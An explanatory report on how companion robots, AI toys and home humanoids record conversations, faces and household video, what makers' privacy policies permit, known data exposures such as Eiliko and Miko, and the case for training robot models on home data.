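# Consent, Privacy and Value Capture When Social Robots Collect Data to Train General AI

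## What a companion robot records and how it becomes training data

A social robot is a physical robot designed to interact with people through speech, expression or touch. Companies sell many of them as companion robots, for company, care or emotional support. To hold a conversation, such a robot needs microphones, usually cameras and often a connection to remote servers. The recordings that let it answer its owner can also train artificial intelligence, so a family that buys a robot to keep a child or grandparent company may be supplying training data for AI systems it will never see. People disagree about whether companies should be allowed to use the recordings this way, whose permission they need and who should profit. Much of that disagreement depends on what the robots record and where the recordings can go.

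Two related products, AI toys and home humanoids, raise the same question. An AI toy, often a plush animal or small robot, converses using a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A home humanoid is a human-shaped robot that a household buys or hires for chores. These categories can overlap. Moxie, a robot that the Californian company Embodied designed to support emotional and social development in children aged 5 to 10, is both a companion robot and an AI toy.

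A general model, or foundation model, is one that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks. *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (Lisondra, Benhabib and Nejat, 2025) reviews how robots in homes and hospitals use such models to interpret spoken requests and camera images and, in the case of "vision-language-action" models, to choose movements. A general model may generate a companion robot's conversation, and the robot's recordings may help train a later general model. A company can use general models in its robots for years without ever using the robots' recordings to train one.

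### What the robot takes in

In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the household robots on sale at Amazon in February 2024 and combined the features of five (EBO X, Astro, Eilik, Misa and Loona) to give interviewees a realistic product to react to. The combined robot had visual and voice recognition, expressive communication, personalisation, navigation and mapping, and an internet connection. About half of the 19 Americans they interviewed did not know the term "social robot", although all owned smart-home devices and had used AI chatbots.

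Those features produce speech recordings, video, measurements of faces and maps of rooms. Some robots add touch sensors, and nearly any robot can log when and how people use it. These logs can reveal a good deal. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), researchers placed a social robot in family homes and logged casual chats, activities, whether the robot was on or off, and the content of the conversations. Families also filled in a shared spreadsheet to customise the robot. One sample row lists Lucy and Tom leaving for school at 7:22 a.m.

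Software can also draw inferences from the recordings, and Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Personalisation* that the distinctive privacy harm lies in these inferences rather than in the collection. A robot that adapts to one person builds a user model, a stored description of that person's preferences, traits and habits. By combining signals across sessions, the software can infer details of the person's health, mood, relationships and routines that they never mentioned. Even inputs that are trivial on their own, such as later mornings, shorter answers and fewer visitors, might together suggest depression. In Moxie's case, the inferences included a child's vocabulary level and reading comprehension.

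### How a robot differs from a phone or a smart speaker

Phones have cameras and microphones, and smart speakers listen for a wake word. But a phone goes where its owner carries it, and a speaker stays on its shelf, where a guest can at least notice it. A robot that drives itself from room to room has no fixed sensing area, and Andriella and colleagues argue that this makes the limits of its sensing much harder for bystanders to anticipate. A bystander here is anyone the robot records who did not buy it or set it up. One of the 19 people Bell and colleagues interviewed pictured the robot going through her purse to look at her credit cards, but only a few worried about its movement at all.

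Cameras record people who say nothing. A smart speaker records an argument, while a robot with a camera can also record who else was in the room and what their facial expressions were.

Andriella and colleagues stress that a robot can also elicit information by talking to people, whereas a passive sensor only picks up what is already there. *Moxie Robot* (2023), a privacy review by the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, notes that one of the first things Moxie asks in a demonstration is "where is 'here'?" A child who answers reveals their location. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) uses invented study scenarios to explore the same worry. In one, a child tells an AI toy a secret and the toy later brings it up in front of the family. In another, the toy no longer remembers who the child's friends are and offers a longer memory in return for a paid subscription.

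The evidence is less settled on whether a robot's physical body makes people more open. Andriella and colleagues cite a review of 65 studies in which people formed better impressions of physical robots than of on-screen versions, and an experiment that found no significant difference between people's trust in a robot and in a smart speaker.

### One sentence through Moxie

Moxie is a useful example because its maker, Embodied, described the robot's data flow in unusual detail in its *Privacy Policy* (2023), last updated that December. Mozilla's reviewers described much the same data flow a few weeks earlier, but they relied on the policy then in force. Their review therefore supports this reading of the policy but does not verify what the robot does.

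Suppose a child says "Hello Moxie" and then "I cried at school because Ben is moving away."

Until it detects a wake phrase, Moxie shows closed eyes and drifting bubbles on its screen. During this time, software on the robot checks sound for the phrase, and the robot stores no audio and collects no video. If the software finds a possible match with low confidence, the robot encrypts the snippet and sends it to Google's speech recognition service for a second check. Household talk that only resembles "Hello Moxie" can therefore leave the home while the robot still looks asleep.

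Once Moxie's eyes open, its camera and microphones start collecting data in earnest, and a blue light bar shows that the robot is listening. The robot encrypts the recording of the sentence about Ben and sends it to Google's cloud transcription service, which returns the text and deletes the audio. Embodied's language software then tries to produce a reply. If the software can't handle a question, some of the transcript goes to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's model drafts an answer, Embodied filters it, and Moxie speaks it.

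According to Embodied, OpenAI received no user identifier with the text and did not store it. But the prompt could include the child's nickname, and the sentence contains Ben's name and references to a school and the crying. Mozilla's reviewers therefore questioned how much removing an identifier protects a child who treats the robot as a diary.

Moxie also sent a copy of the transcript to separate cloud storage, where Embodied could keep it for 18 months. The company said it used transcripts to understand what the child had said, to respond, and to "improve the AI". The last use makes a stored conversation possible training material. Moxie also collected nonverbal data as the child spoke, through a camera that observed the child's face and touch sensors that would have registered a hug.

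| What Moxie took in | What Embodied kept | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Transcript | Up to 18 months |
| Video of the face | Facial-expression datapoints, computed on the robot | Up to 18 months |
| Images of the registered child | Datapoints for recognising the child | Life of the account, or until 36 months of inactivity |
| Touches, hugs, positions of people and objects, responses | Interaction data | 3 months with exact times, 18 months with relative times |
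| Books read, missions completed, time spent | Activity data, including an estimated vocabulary level | 36 months |
| Several of the above in combination | "Insight data" on language progress, engagement and reading speed | 36 months |

Embodied's policy was to delete raw audio and video as soon as a transcript or a set of datapoints existed. It kept transcripts for 18 months and its assessments of the child for three years. This only partly protected the child's privacy, because a year later nobody could replay the child's voice, but someone could still look up how the child's language was developing.

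The policy is inconsistent about the datapoints used to recognise a child. In one passage Embodied can see them but cannot link them to a user, and a few lines later it cannot see them but can link them. If a friend asked Moxie to remember them, the friend's image datapoints and transcripts would be stored under the account of the child who owned the robot. When a parent deleted an account, Embodied deleted the family's personal information but kept the aggregated, anonymised data.

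How much of this traffic the robot needed is unclear. When Embodied announced its closure in December 2024, Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that Moxie's abilities required a constant connection to AI in the cloud. Embodied told owners that the cloud services "cannot be replicated locally", but then released OpenMoxie, which its *OpenMoxie Release* describes as a locally hosted way to run the robot without the company's servers.

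### From a log to training data

To train a model on a stored transcript, someone has to select it, clean it, often label it, and feed it to a learning procedure. Companion-robot makers do not publish step-by-step accounts of this work, so the clearest accounts come from research on chatbots and experimental robots.

Filtering can remove most of a dataset. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) started with 529,428 chatbot conversations that had passed a screen for toxic content. Keeping only the English ones left 284,168. Removing recurring prompt templates, which do not reflect real users, left 135,901, about a quarter of the original set. A robot maker would face other kinds of noise, such as television sound, half-sentences and two siblings talking at once.

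Labelling attaches a judgement or description to each record. People can do it by hand. In the family-robot study above, one researcher coded every transcript and a second independently coded a subset, though for analysis, not training. AI models now do much of this work. The chatbot researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short description of what the user wanted in each of the 135,901 conversations. They also found 20,148 conversations in which the user criticised the assistant at least once.

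Users' reactions to a robot can serve as cheaper training labels. The established way to refine a model's behaviour relies on curated datasets in which people or AI systems rate or rank answers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a newer approach that learns from reactions in ordinary conversations. A child who tells a robot "no, I meant the other story" has unknowingly marked its previous reply as wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method that also uses a person's long-term conversation history, and it reports clear gains over strong baselines when measured for individual users. The experiments used fixed data, so larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning are still a forecast. If the forecast is right, a companion robot that talks to the same person every evening would be a very good source of training data.

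A recording can enter a model's training at one of two stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. Fine-tuning later adjusts an existing model with a smaller, more selective dataset. A conversation used in pretraining influences every later use of the model, while one used in fine-tuning may affect only a single company's version. In either case, the model may store parts of the conversation closely enough for others to recover them, which researchers call memorisation.

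*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows the whole process of turning what a household robot records into training data. The paper presents a simulated test of a robot's social skills and a model trained to do better on it. Most of the team works at the company LUDO Robotics. They assembled 503,712 "training rows", each covering one decision by the robot. A row contains the history up to that moment, what the robot currently sees and hears, and the reasoning and action that the model should learn to produce. Larger AI models wrote most of the reasoning, and others filtered it.

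About a tenth of the rows came from a public dataset of recorded conversations between friends, relatives, coworkers and strangers. In each conversation, an AI model chose one speaker to be the robot, and that person's words became the robot's lines. The team pasted the other person's image from the video into a photograph of a room. Another 3,231 rows came from real homes, where a person playing the robot took photographs while doing tasks. Most of the rest came from robot demonstrations, simulators and AI-written stories, and none of the data came from customers' companion robots.

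The team used the rows to fine-tune Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model with downloadable weights, in 49 hours on four graphics processors. Its pass rate on the 750 test episodes rose from 26.8% to 52.9%. Some of the training episodes shared the test's simulator and scoring, so Kim and colleagues do not treat the gain as evidence of better social reasoning elsewhere. The training changed only a small add-on and left the original model's weights frozen, so other users of Qwen received nothing from these recordings. For a company with a few hundred thousand usable records, this is a cheap and plausible way to use them.

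### Conversation, emotion and movement

Some of the data a robot collects is more useful than the rest for training general models. Conversations are the easiest to reuse, because transcripts are text and language models learn from text. Some kinds of conversation, such as children's talk at home, are also scarce. In *Baby Scale* (2026), researchers trained language models on transcripts from about 1,500 hours of video of children's everyday life at home, which yielded roughly 2.8 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The main archive of child speech, CHILDES, holds only about 29 million English words, so for larger datasets the researchers used conversations generated by GPT-4. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) reports that synthetic dialogue differs from real dialogue on a range of linguistic measures, and that fine-tuning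 a small model on real transcripts brought its rates of sentence fragments and commands close to the natural ones. The maker of a popular talking toy would hold a great deal of the real child conversation that these researchers lack.

Affective data is data about emotion, such as facial expression, tone of voice or touch. Moxie Robots, the company that now runs the Moxie robot, lists facial-expression datapoints among the things that may count as health data in its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Notice* (2025). Numbers in one maker's private format are probably of little use to anybody else's model, but emotional content in words can be used wherever a transcript can. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reused 560 disclosures that 21 university students had made to a robot called QTrobot over five supportive sessions as a dataset for comparing the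 robot with human therapists.

Physical action data pairs what a robot saw with what it did next. Kim and colleagues cut demonstrations into segments such as picking up, placing and navigating, and attached the camera image from the moment of decision to each. In some of the data, they kept failed grasps as examples of failure. A talking plush animal produces almost no data of this kind, but a home humanoid produces a lot, especially under teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while seeing through its cameras. Every teleoperated session pairs a view of someone's home with a skilled human response. Sprout, a humanoid that can dance and pick up toys, was being operated remotely when photographed for Fortune's *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026).

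### How the data could reach a general model

Robot data can reach a general model most directly when the robot's maker trains its own models. Embodied used its AI platform, SocialX, to analyse children's data and develop new products, but nothing in its policy suggests that SocialX was a general model. Amazon is better placed because it sells the Astro home robot, has bought Sprout's maker, and develops the Nova family of general models. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers, found that all six, including Amazon, train on what people type into their chatbots. Nova's interface carries a notice that Amazon may retain interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". That notice concerns a chatbot, however, and does not show that Nova has been trained on anything an Astro or a Sprout recorded. The report of the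 purchase does not mention data.

A robot maker without a general model usually rents one, so the supplier receives what customers say to the robot. Google and OpenAI were such suppliers for Moxie. Its maker, Embodied, stated that OpenAI stored nothing, which would rule out training, but also referred parents to OpenAI's privacy policy to learn how OpenAI uses personal information. A supplier's terms for its own chatbot may not apply to business customers, so whether it can train on the data depends on its contract with the robot maker. Moxie's new operator states that its contracts limit what its AI suppliers may do with personal data and that it will name those suppliers on request.

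The data can also change hands if the company is sold. In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied promises to securely delete all personal data when the company dissolves, but also says that if someone buys the company or its services, user data will pass to the buyer, who will determine its use subject to the buyer's own policy and the law. Moxie Robots, a separate company, later acquired the rights to the robot. It tells owners that their data has "NOT been transferred", so returning families start again with a Moxie that does not remember their child. The recordings apparently did not move with the sale, but it is unclear whether Embodied deleted them.

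The former president of Jibo, which made an earlier social robot of the same name, told The Robot Report that the company had sold its assets by late 2018 but, citing confidentiality, would not confirm who had bought them.

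## What makers of companion robots and AI toys do with the recordings

A member of an online forum for home robot owners shared a YouTube video that had worried them. Its presenter believed that big corporations were using companion robots to mine users' data, for instance by profiling faces to study emotion. The presenter thought this data would train neural networks and eventually help create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The member already owned an Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and a Loona, a small robot pet, and was waiting for a Moxie. They were surprised to learn that Sony had helped fund Moxie.

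Embodied used video of children's faces to judge their emotions. Sony invested in Embodied, but buying shares in a company does not give an investor its customer records. Embodied said its robot and app shared information with Google, OpenAI and PRIVO, a service that verifies parents' consent. It did not list Sony. There is no documented case of a robot's records being used to develop AGI.

The member added that it was all in the privacy policy anyway, for each user to read and think over. That is fair advice up to a point, but a policy sets out what a company may do with the recordings, and outsiders seldom see what it actually does with them.

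### What the policies permit

Two documents cover Moxie, one from each of its owners. Miko, based in Mumbai, sells the Miko 3 and Miko Mini, small talking robots for children. On 30 March it last updated the *Privacy policy* (2026) that covers them. ElliQ is a tabletop companion robot for older people. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) dates from 11 June.

| Product and policy | What the maker may keep | What the maker may do with it | Who else may receive it | How to refuse |
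|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moxie: Embodied, December 2023 | Transcripts and facial-expression data for 18 months, progress assessments for 36 | "Improve the AI" and develop new products | Google, and OpenAI for some transcripts; Embodied stated that OpenAI stored nothing | Withdraw consent, which disables the robot |
| Moxie: Moxie Robots, December 2025 | Transcripts, face data, reading and progress data; no period given | "Improve the business", build profiles, create de-identified data | Unnamed AI providers, under contractual limits | Withdraw consent, or delete everything in the app |
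| Miko 3 and Mini: Miko, March 2026 | Transcripts "without Personal Data", until the account closes or lies idle for two years or more | Develop new products, but not train AI on a child's personal data | Unnamed service providers, including speech-to-text companies | Withdraw consent, which deletes the account |
| ElliQ: Intuition Robotics, June 2025 | Text, audio and video of conversations, and health information, for at least 6 years after use ends | Improve services and develop new ones | Unnamed vendors, some of which may use it for their own purposes | Do not use ElliQ, or withdraw consent and have the company delete the data |

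Three of the four documents don't mention training AI models and use the broader words "improve" and "develop" instead. Improving a product can mean that an engineer reads a failed conversation and rewrites one of the robot's instructions, or that a team fine-tunes a language model on a million transcripts. Embodied did not limit what its "new content, features, services and products" could be, so they could have included a general model as well as a new bedtime story.

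Parents could give Embodied only a single consent, which covered every use of the data. Withdrawing it in the app turned Moxie off for every child on the account. Embodied explained that Moxie relies on processing audio and video, which is true of any robot that holds conversations and reads faces. But Moxie could answer a child without Embodied keeping the child's words for 18 months or using them to improve its AI. Some of the storage did serve families, because the progress reports in the parents' app drew on transcripts. Still, a parent could not accept the conversations and reports while refusing the other uses.

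Deleting the data afterwards could also fail. Embodied filed transcripts under a code that it could not trace to a family. This protected the child's identity, but it meant that parents needed the app or a recovery key to find their child's records. If they lost both, Embodied could not carry out a request to delete everything. Erasing a transcript also does not change a model that a company has already trained on it.

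Embodied also changed its terms over the robot's lifetime. Its *Children's Privacy Statement* (2021) described the handling of transcripts, including their use to "improve the AI", in almost the same words as in 2023, but did not mention OpenAI. By December 2023, some of what children told Moxie was going to OpenAI. In a change that favoured privacy, Embodied went from sending images of the child to cloud storage in 2021 to sending only datapoints computed from them by 2023.

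Of the four companies, only Miko addresses training directly. Its data retention schedule includes the note "Child's Personal data is not used for any AI model training." But Miko also saves transcripts of what children say and the robot's answers, and it describes these as containing no personal data, so by its own description the promise does not apply to them. The company may also create de-identified data from personal information, share anonymous user data with outside game developers and develop new products. Nothing suggests that Miko trains on its transcripts, but a parent could wrongly take the note to rule this out.

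Removing a child's name from a transcript gives the child some protection but hardly reduces the transcript's value as training data, since a model can learn how six-year-olds talk without their names. A company's promise to protect children's identities therefore mostly leaves open whether it will train on their recordings.

Other parts of Miko's policy are hard to reconcile. Miko says it shares audio files with no third party, but lists speech-to-text companies among the service providers that may receive personal information. It says it may use voice recordings to improve its voice recognition software, but also that it deletes the audio after transcription and that training for accents and the wake phrase happens entirely on the robot. These statements are compatible if all of the improvement happens on the robot, but parents have to infer that. The retention period is also unclear. Miko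 deletes a child's profile 24 months after the account becomes inactive, and defines an inactive account as one with no login for 24 months. Read literally, that means deletion four years after the last login, although Miko's description of the warning email suggests two. On its website, Miko tells parents that temporary interaction data is "auto-purged".

Miko promises not to use face and voice biometrics, the measurements that identify a particular child, for unrelated model training unless a parent separately agrees. A parent can refuse and still keep the robot. The other makers could copy this policy.

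Intuition Robotics keeps the most data and keeps it the longest. Its records may include video, audio and text of conversations, along with users' medication, sleep and diagnoses. Because it keeps personal information for at least six years after someone stops using its robot, ElliQ, it may hold recordings of customers who have since died. Unplugging the robot doesn't delete the data, but customers can have it deleted, with exceptions for legal obligations, if they withdraw consent and notify customer support.

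Intuition Robotics denies its service providers any independent right to use customers' data, but a few lines later it lists vendors "who also use such information for their internal purposes", under those vendors' own policies. A vendor whose policies allow training could therefore train its models on ElliQ's conversations without breaking ElliQ's policy. Of the four documents, this one gives outside AI companies the most room to use customers' data, although no vendor is known to have used this permission. The company's public statements are also more reassuring than its policy. On its website, Intuition Robotics calls itself compliant with HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of medical records, but in the policy it explains that HIPAA does not apply to ElliQ and that it tries to follow the law's rules voluntarily.

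### Toy makers and their suppliers

For smaller companies that rent all of their AI, the suppliers' terms matter more than their own. Under Bondu's privacy policy for its plush AI toy, outside providers process a child's voice in real time and do not retain it, but the text may stay on file. Moxie and Miko work in much the same way. The text that remains is the part most useful for training a language model.

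BabyMilu (2026), which makes another AI companion product, is unusually specific about its supplier. It sends data through the programming interface OpenAI sells to businesses. According to BabyMilu's policy of 3 March, OpenAI does not train its models on this data and keeps it for up to 30 days to check for abuse. A second supplier, ElevenLabs, produces the voice and receives only text that the AI has written. Embodied had stated that OpenAI stored nothing. Both accounts may be accurate, since they date from different years and OpenAI's terms vary among business customers, but parents cannot check either one.

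Faraday Future, an electric-car company that also runs a platform on which young people create skills for robots, states in its *COPPA Notice* that it does not use a child's information "to train general-purpose AI models". The notice is named after the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. This is clearer than the policies of the makers of Moxie and ElliQ, which leave open whether users' data may train such models. Faraday Future's statement does not rule out training a specialised model, and the company does use aggregated, de-identified technical data to improve its service.

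Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises American families on media and technology, states that data from AI toys is "often shared with third parties or used to train AI models". Toy makers' own policies confirm the sharing. The training is much harder to confirm for any particular toy, and because of the "or", the statement could be true even if no company trained models on the data.

### What outsiders found

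In October 2026, outsiders gained access to records held by Energize Lab, which makes the talking companion robot Eiliko. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) recounts The Verge's investigation. A security researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko, or about 190 per robot. More than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children.

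The maker's software had analysed the conversations to record people's names, ages, jobs, relationships and personality traits, and stored the results in profiles alongside email addresses. One entry described a 52-year-old customer service worker as kind and hardworking, and as someone who "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated". When Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide", it returned passages in which users had asked about death.

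A Verge reporter also bought an Eiliko to test, talked to it for ten minutes and asked whether it shared what it heard. It replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

The company did not answer questions about the exposure. Under EnergizeLab's *Software Privacy Policy* (2025), in force since 9 July of that year, using the products counts as consent to the company's handling of the user's information, which it collects partly to improve the products. That wording would probably cover training a model. The investigation did not find that EnergizeLab had trained a model on the conversations, and the profiles may have served only to make each robot more personal. But if the company or a buyer ever wanted training data, much of the transcribing, sorting and describing was already done.

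Miko had a smaller exposure, which came to light when two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, checked the company's answers. They wrote to Miko in December 2025, and after it replied, their staff recorded the network traffic of a Miko 3. According to a U.S. Senate letter (2026) that the two sent on 11 February, Miko had left what appeared to be all of the toy's spoken responses open to the public, going back to December. Anyone could download the robot's side of thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of conversations.

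These were recordings of the robot's voice, so they do not contradict Miko's promise that it stores no recordings of children. But they show that Miko was keeping more of each conversation than a parent might guess, and a robot's answers can reveal much of what a child has just said.

The senators asked which AI models Miko uses, which companies receive its data, what it does with data on users' "emotional states" and why it may keep biometric data for up to three years. Seven weeks later, Miko's revised policy still contained the emotional-states wording and the three-year limit, and it named no supplier of AI models. However, Miko did add a switch that turns off open-ended AI conversation and leaves only preset stories and maths games, according to Tampa Free Press' *Lawmakers Say Your Child's Robot Is Listening*. Future robots will ship with that conversation off until a parent turns it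 on. For parents who worry about recordings, this is more useful than most privacy settings, because without open-ended conversations there are no transcripts of them.

Loona, one of the robots the forum member owned, has attracted similar criticism. Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, singles out Loona and Miko 3 in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) as toys that take surveillance further than others do. The group is concerned about what the toys collect and who gets access to it.

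### Moxie after Embodied

A company holding this kind of data can fail, as Embodied, the maker of Moxie, did. News of its closure broke on 10 December 2024, according to Axios. Embodied said in its closing notice that a lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute, and that Moxie would probably stop working within days.

Parents lost both the robot and the means to delete their child's records. Deletion went through the app and the company's support staff, and the notice warned that neither would remain available. Families who had not already deleted their data could only wait to see whether Embodied would erase it or a buyer would take it over.

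Children and adults kept talking to Moxie in the meantime. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes a TikTok video in which an owner named Heather says farewell to the robot. Moxie tells her it values their friendship and asks whether she has "a special moment or memory" to share before they part. Heather could not have known then who would end up with her answer.

Embodied's final release, the OpenMoxie software, was a fragile fix. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* cautions that volunteers, not Embodied, support it, and that many owners may have missed the chance to install the update it needs.

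A different company, Moxie Robots, Inc., now owns the robot. Kush Taneja, who had earlier started FamPay, a payment-card company for teenagers, founded it in 2025, according to Moxie Robots' *About Us* page. The company accepts no liability for Embodied's terms. The App Store's *Moxie Robot App* listing still names Embodied as the developer, most likely because the new company took over the old listing along with the robot. According to the listing, the app may collect contact details, user content and identifiers and link them to a user's identity.

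The notice from the new company, Moxie Robots, took effect on 6 December 2025. It covers only the health data of people in Connecticut, Maryland, Washington and Nevada, but its definition of health data is broad enough to include transcripts of a child's conversations. The notice allows Moxie Robots to use this data to improve its business, build profiles of its customers and create de-identified data, which no longer counts as health data. The company may also disclose the data to another company while negotiating a merger or similar deal.

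The notice also lists "faceprint" data among the things the company may collect, but Moxie Robots tells customers that the robot cannot recognise faces yet. The notice therefore permits more than the robot currently does.

The same answers encourage parents to correct Moxie often, because it "learns from feedback". This seems to refer to the robot's memory, a set of stored notes about one family that a company can update without training any model. Owners can export their data or delete all of it in the app, and can stop the robot from listening for its wake phrase while it sleeps. The company charges $39 a month. A business that relies on subscriptions has less need to sell data, but data is just as useful to it for improving its product.

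### How strong the evidence is for each route

The best evidence concerns makers that use customers' data to improve their own robots. The Robot Report, a trade publication, wrote that Dor Skuler, who heads Intuition Robotics, and his team had used "data from real user interactions" in field trials to improve the way ElliQ interacts. It is unknown whether they trained a model on the data or only redesigned the robot's behaviour. ElliQ can also now estimate from ordinary conversation how well a person copes with everyday tasks. The terms for Moxie and ElliQ do not rule out using customers' data to train a general model, but no maker of a companion robot is known to have done so.

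Suppliers do receive the data, as Embodied and BabyMilu have both said. The idea that they also train on it is mostly a suspicion, but an understandable one. The 2025 study of six large chatbot developers found that all six train on their users' chats, and that those with other popular products, such as Google and Meta, disclose that they may use data from those products to train language models or to personalise chatbots. The researchers warned about the power of default settings, companies that keep chats indefinitely and the use of sensitive personal information to build models.

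But a toy company has its own contract with its supplier, and BabyMilu says its contract with OpenAI rules out training. ElliQ's policy leaves open the possibility of training by some vendors. The study is most relevant to a company like Amazon, which both develops general models and sells robots.

Privacy policies most openly allow customers' data to change hands through a sale of the company. Embodied, Miko, Intuition Robotics and Moxie Robots all reserve the right to transfer or disclose it in some kind of business deal. The evidence that data has moved this way is weak, and in Moxie's case the buyer denies it. Fortune reported that Amazon bought Fauna Robotics, the maker of the Sprout humanoid, less than two months after Fauna introduced the robot, so there can have been little household data to buy. Aldebaran, the bankrupt maker of the NAO and Pepper robots, may provide a better test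 because schools and shops have used its robots for years. Six Degrees of Robotics thought another company might acquire its assets.

Several policies would therefore allow the practice described in the video that worried the forum member, but nobody has shown that it happens. This lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, because training happens inside companies and a finished model does not come with a list of the conversations used to train it. EnergizeLab's customers learned how much the company had stored only because a researcher got into its servers.

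## The case for training AI on data from robots in people's homes

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up that cleans homes with humanoid robots, explains on its website that it trains AI on video of the work, so customers can learn this before they book. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* quotes the company's explanation that the video is "not a byproduct of the cleaning. It is the training data." This is more explicit than the statements of most companion robot makers, who write vaguely of improving their products. Tau says it knows no way to build a robot that cleans by itself except to "learn from real work in real homes".

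Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, the Californian company behind the home humanoid NEO, makes the same case. He told the Wall Street Journal that without owners' data "we won't be able to make the product better", as The Jerusalem Post reported. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* goes further, claiming that humanoids will never become practical without plenty of data from every user and every home.

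### Why homes defeat robots

Homes are cluttered, change constantly and differ from one household to the next, whereas a factory can arrange its floor around a robot and keep it that way. This makes homes perhaps the worst place for an early-stage robot, according to Crowe (2025) in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, call the ability to cope with unfamiliar objects and layouts the key bottleneck for household robots. Yet most of the demonstrations they reviewed feature robots that developers had tuned for one task in one setting, and they advise readers not to assume that a skill carries over until someone has shown that it does.

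Language models overcame a similar problem by learning from an enormous variety of text. Developers could train them on trillions of words that people had already put on the internet, but there is no comparable store of good data on how people handle objects, according to TagTeam's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. A recipe includes draining the pasta but leaves out how to grip a hot pan while tipping it, because readers already know how.

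A robot working in somebody's kitchen records what it saw, how it moved and what happened next, in a room that nobody has arranged for a test. Contrary Research's *1X* reports that the company considers homes the best place to train general-purpose "embodied" AI, which controls a physical body. 1X hopes one model will eventually handle nearly any request, so data from its customers' chores would help train a general model, at least for physical work.

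### How a fleet learns from one robot's mistake

Fleet learning means training one shared model on data from many deployed robots. For example, a humanoid unloading a dishwasher might pull twice on a stuck top rack without moving it. An operator watching through the robot's cameras takes over, lifts the rack slightly, slides it out and hands back control. The robot logs its camera images, its joint positions and every movement the operator made.

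A person or an AI model then has to label the episode by marking where the trouble began, where the operator stepped in and whether the rack came out, and adding a description such as "free a stuck rack". Developers add the episode to thousands of others and retrain the shared model on them. During training, the model predicts the next movement from the camera images and the instruction, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the operator did. Once the new version passes its tests, the company sends it to every robot. A robot in another city may then lift a sticking rack on its first try, though its owner never taught it to.

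Corrections like this are useful because they show the robot how to recover from its own errors. An expert who demonstrates the whole chore will rarely get the rack stuck, so clean demonstrations contain few examples of recovery. Operators should also need to take over less often as the model improves, so that one operator can watch several robots. Crowe therefore calls teleoperation "both a business model and an autonomy pipeline".

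The method also assumes that data from many tasks and places helps with each particular one, and there is decent evidence for this. Rivière and Denain describe a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. On nearly all the tasks, a model trained on broad data and then tuned matched or beat models built for a single task.

With fleet learning, several people may see the inside of the home: the operator during the visit, a labeller afterwards and perhaps an engineer looking into a failure. After retraining, the episode also influences a model that runs in other people's homes.

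### Tau Robotics: no cleaning without recording

Tau opened its service to the public in late July 2026, charging $30 for an hour with one robot. Alex Koch, its chief executive, told KTVU that a human operator and AI jointly control each humanoid. In practice the operator made most of the decisions. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Koch said the robot could not walk upstairs and did not know where to vacuum.

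Cameras on the head and both wrists of Tau's cleaning robot record the whole visit. According to The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026), Tau also logs depth measurements, the robot's own readings and every motion command from the operator, and uses all of it for training. Fleet learning needs these kinds of data. Outside contractors with view-only access help label the data.

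Tau does not blur faces before training. Antipov (2026) reports in *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире* ("The world's cheapest android cleaner"), on the Russian site SecurityLab, that Tau stores the footage encrypted in Google's cloud with no set time limit. Customers also grant Tau a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage that outlasts their account. Tau promises not to sell the data, run facial recognition or match faces from one visit to the next. Koch told CBS News that the company has "full control" over what it collects. That does not fully address a concern raised with the same reporters by Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, that the cameras could pick up bills and receipts lying around.

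Customers must accept recording to get the cleaning, but they can limit it. The robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and customers can put any other room or object off limits. The operator can talk to people in the home but cannot hear them, because the microphones are off. Anyone present can stop the visit, but a guest who doesn't has not necessarily agreed to be recorded. After the visit, customers can ask Tau to delete the video and leave it out of future training. Tau warns that it cannot "un-train" a model that has already learned from the video, so customers who want to keep it out of every model have to ask before it is used. The company keeps a separate record of each job for seven years, including what the robot cleaned and what went wrong.

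This is a harsh bargain, but customers can at least understand it. Parents who bought a Moxie also had to accept every use of the data or none, but they had to guess what "improve the AI" covered.

Tau's economics also suggest that it wants the data more than the fees. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, so at $30 an hour it would have to clean for nearly 1,700 hours to cover that cost, even if Tau paid its operators nothing. Tau says the recording is why the service is "priced the way it is". By November the price had become $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, still $30 per robot, or $100 for a single visit, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), which summarises the magazine's report.

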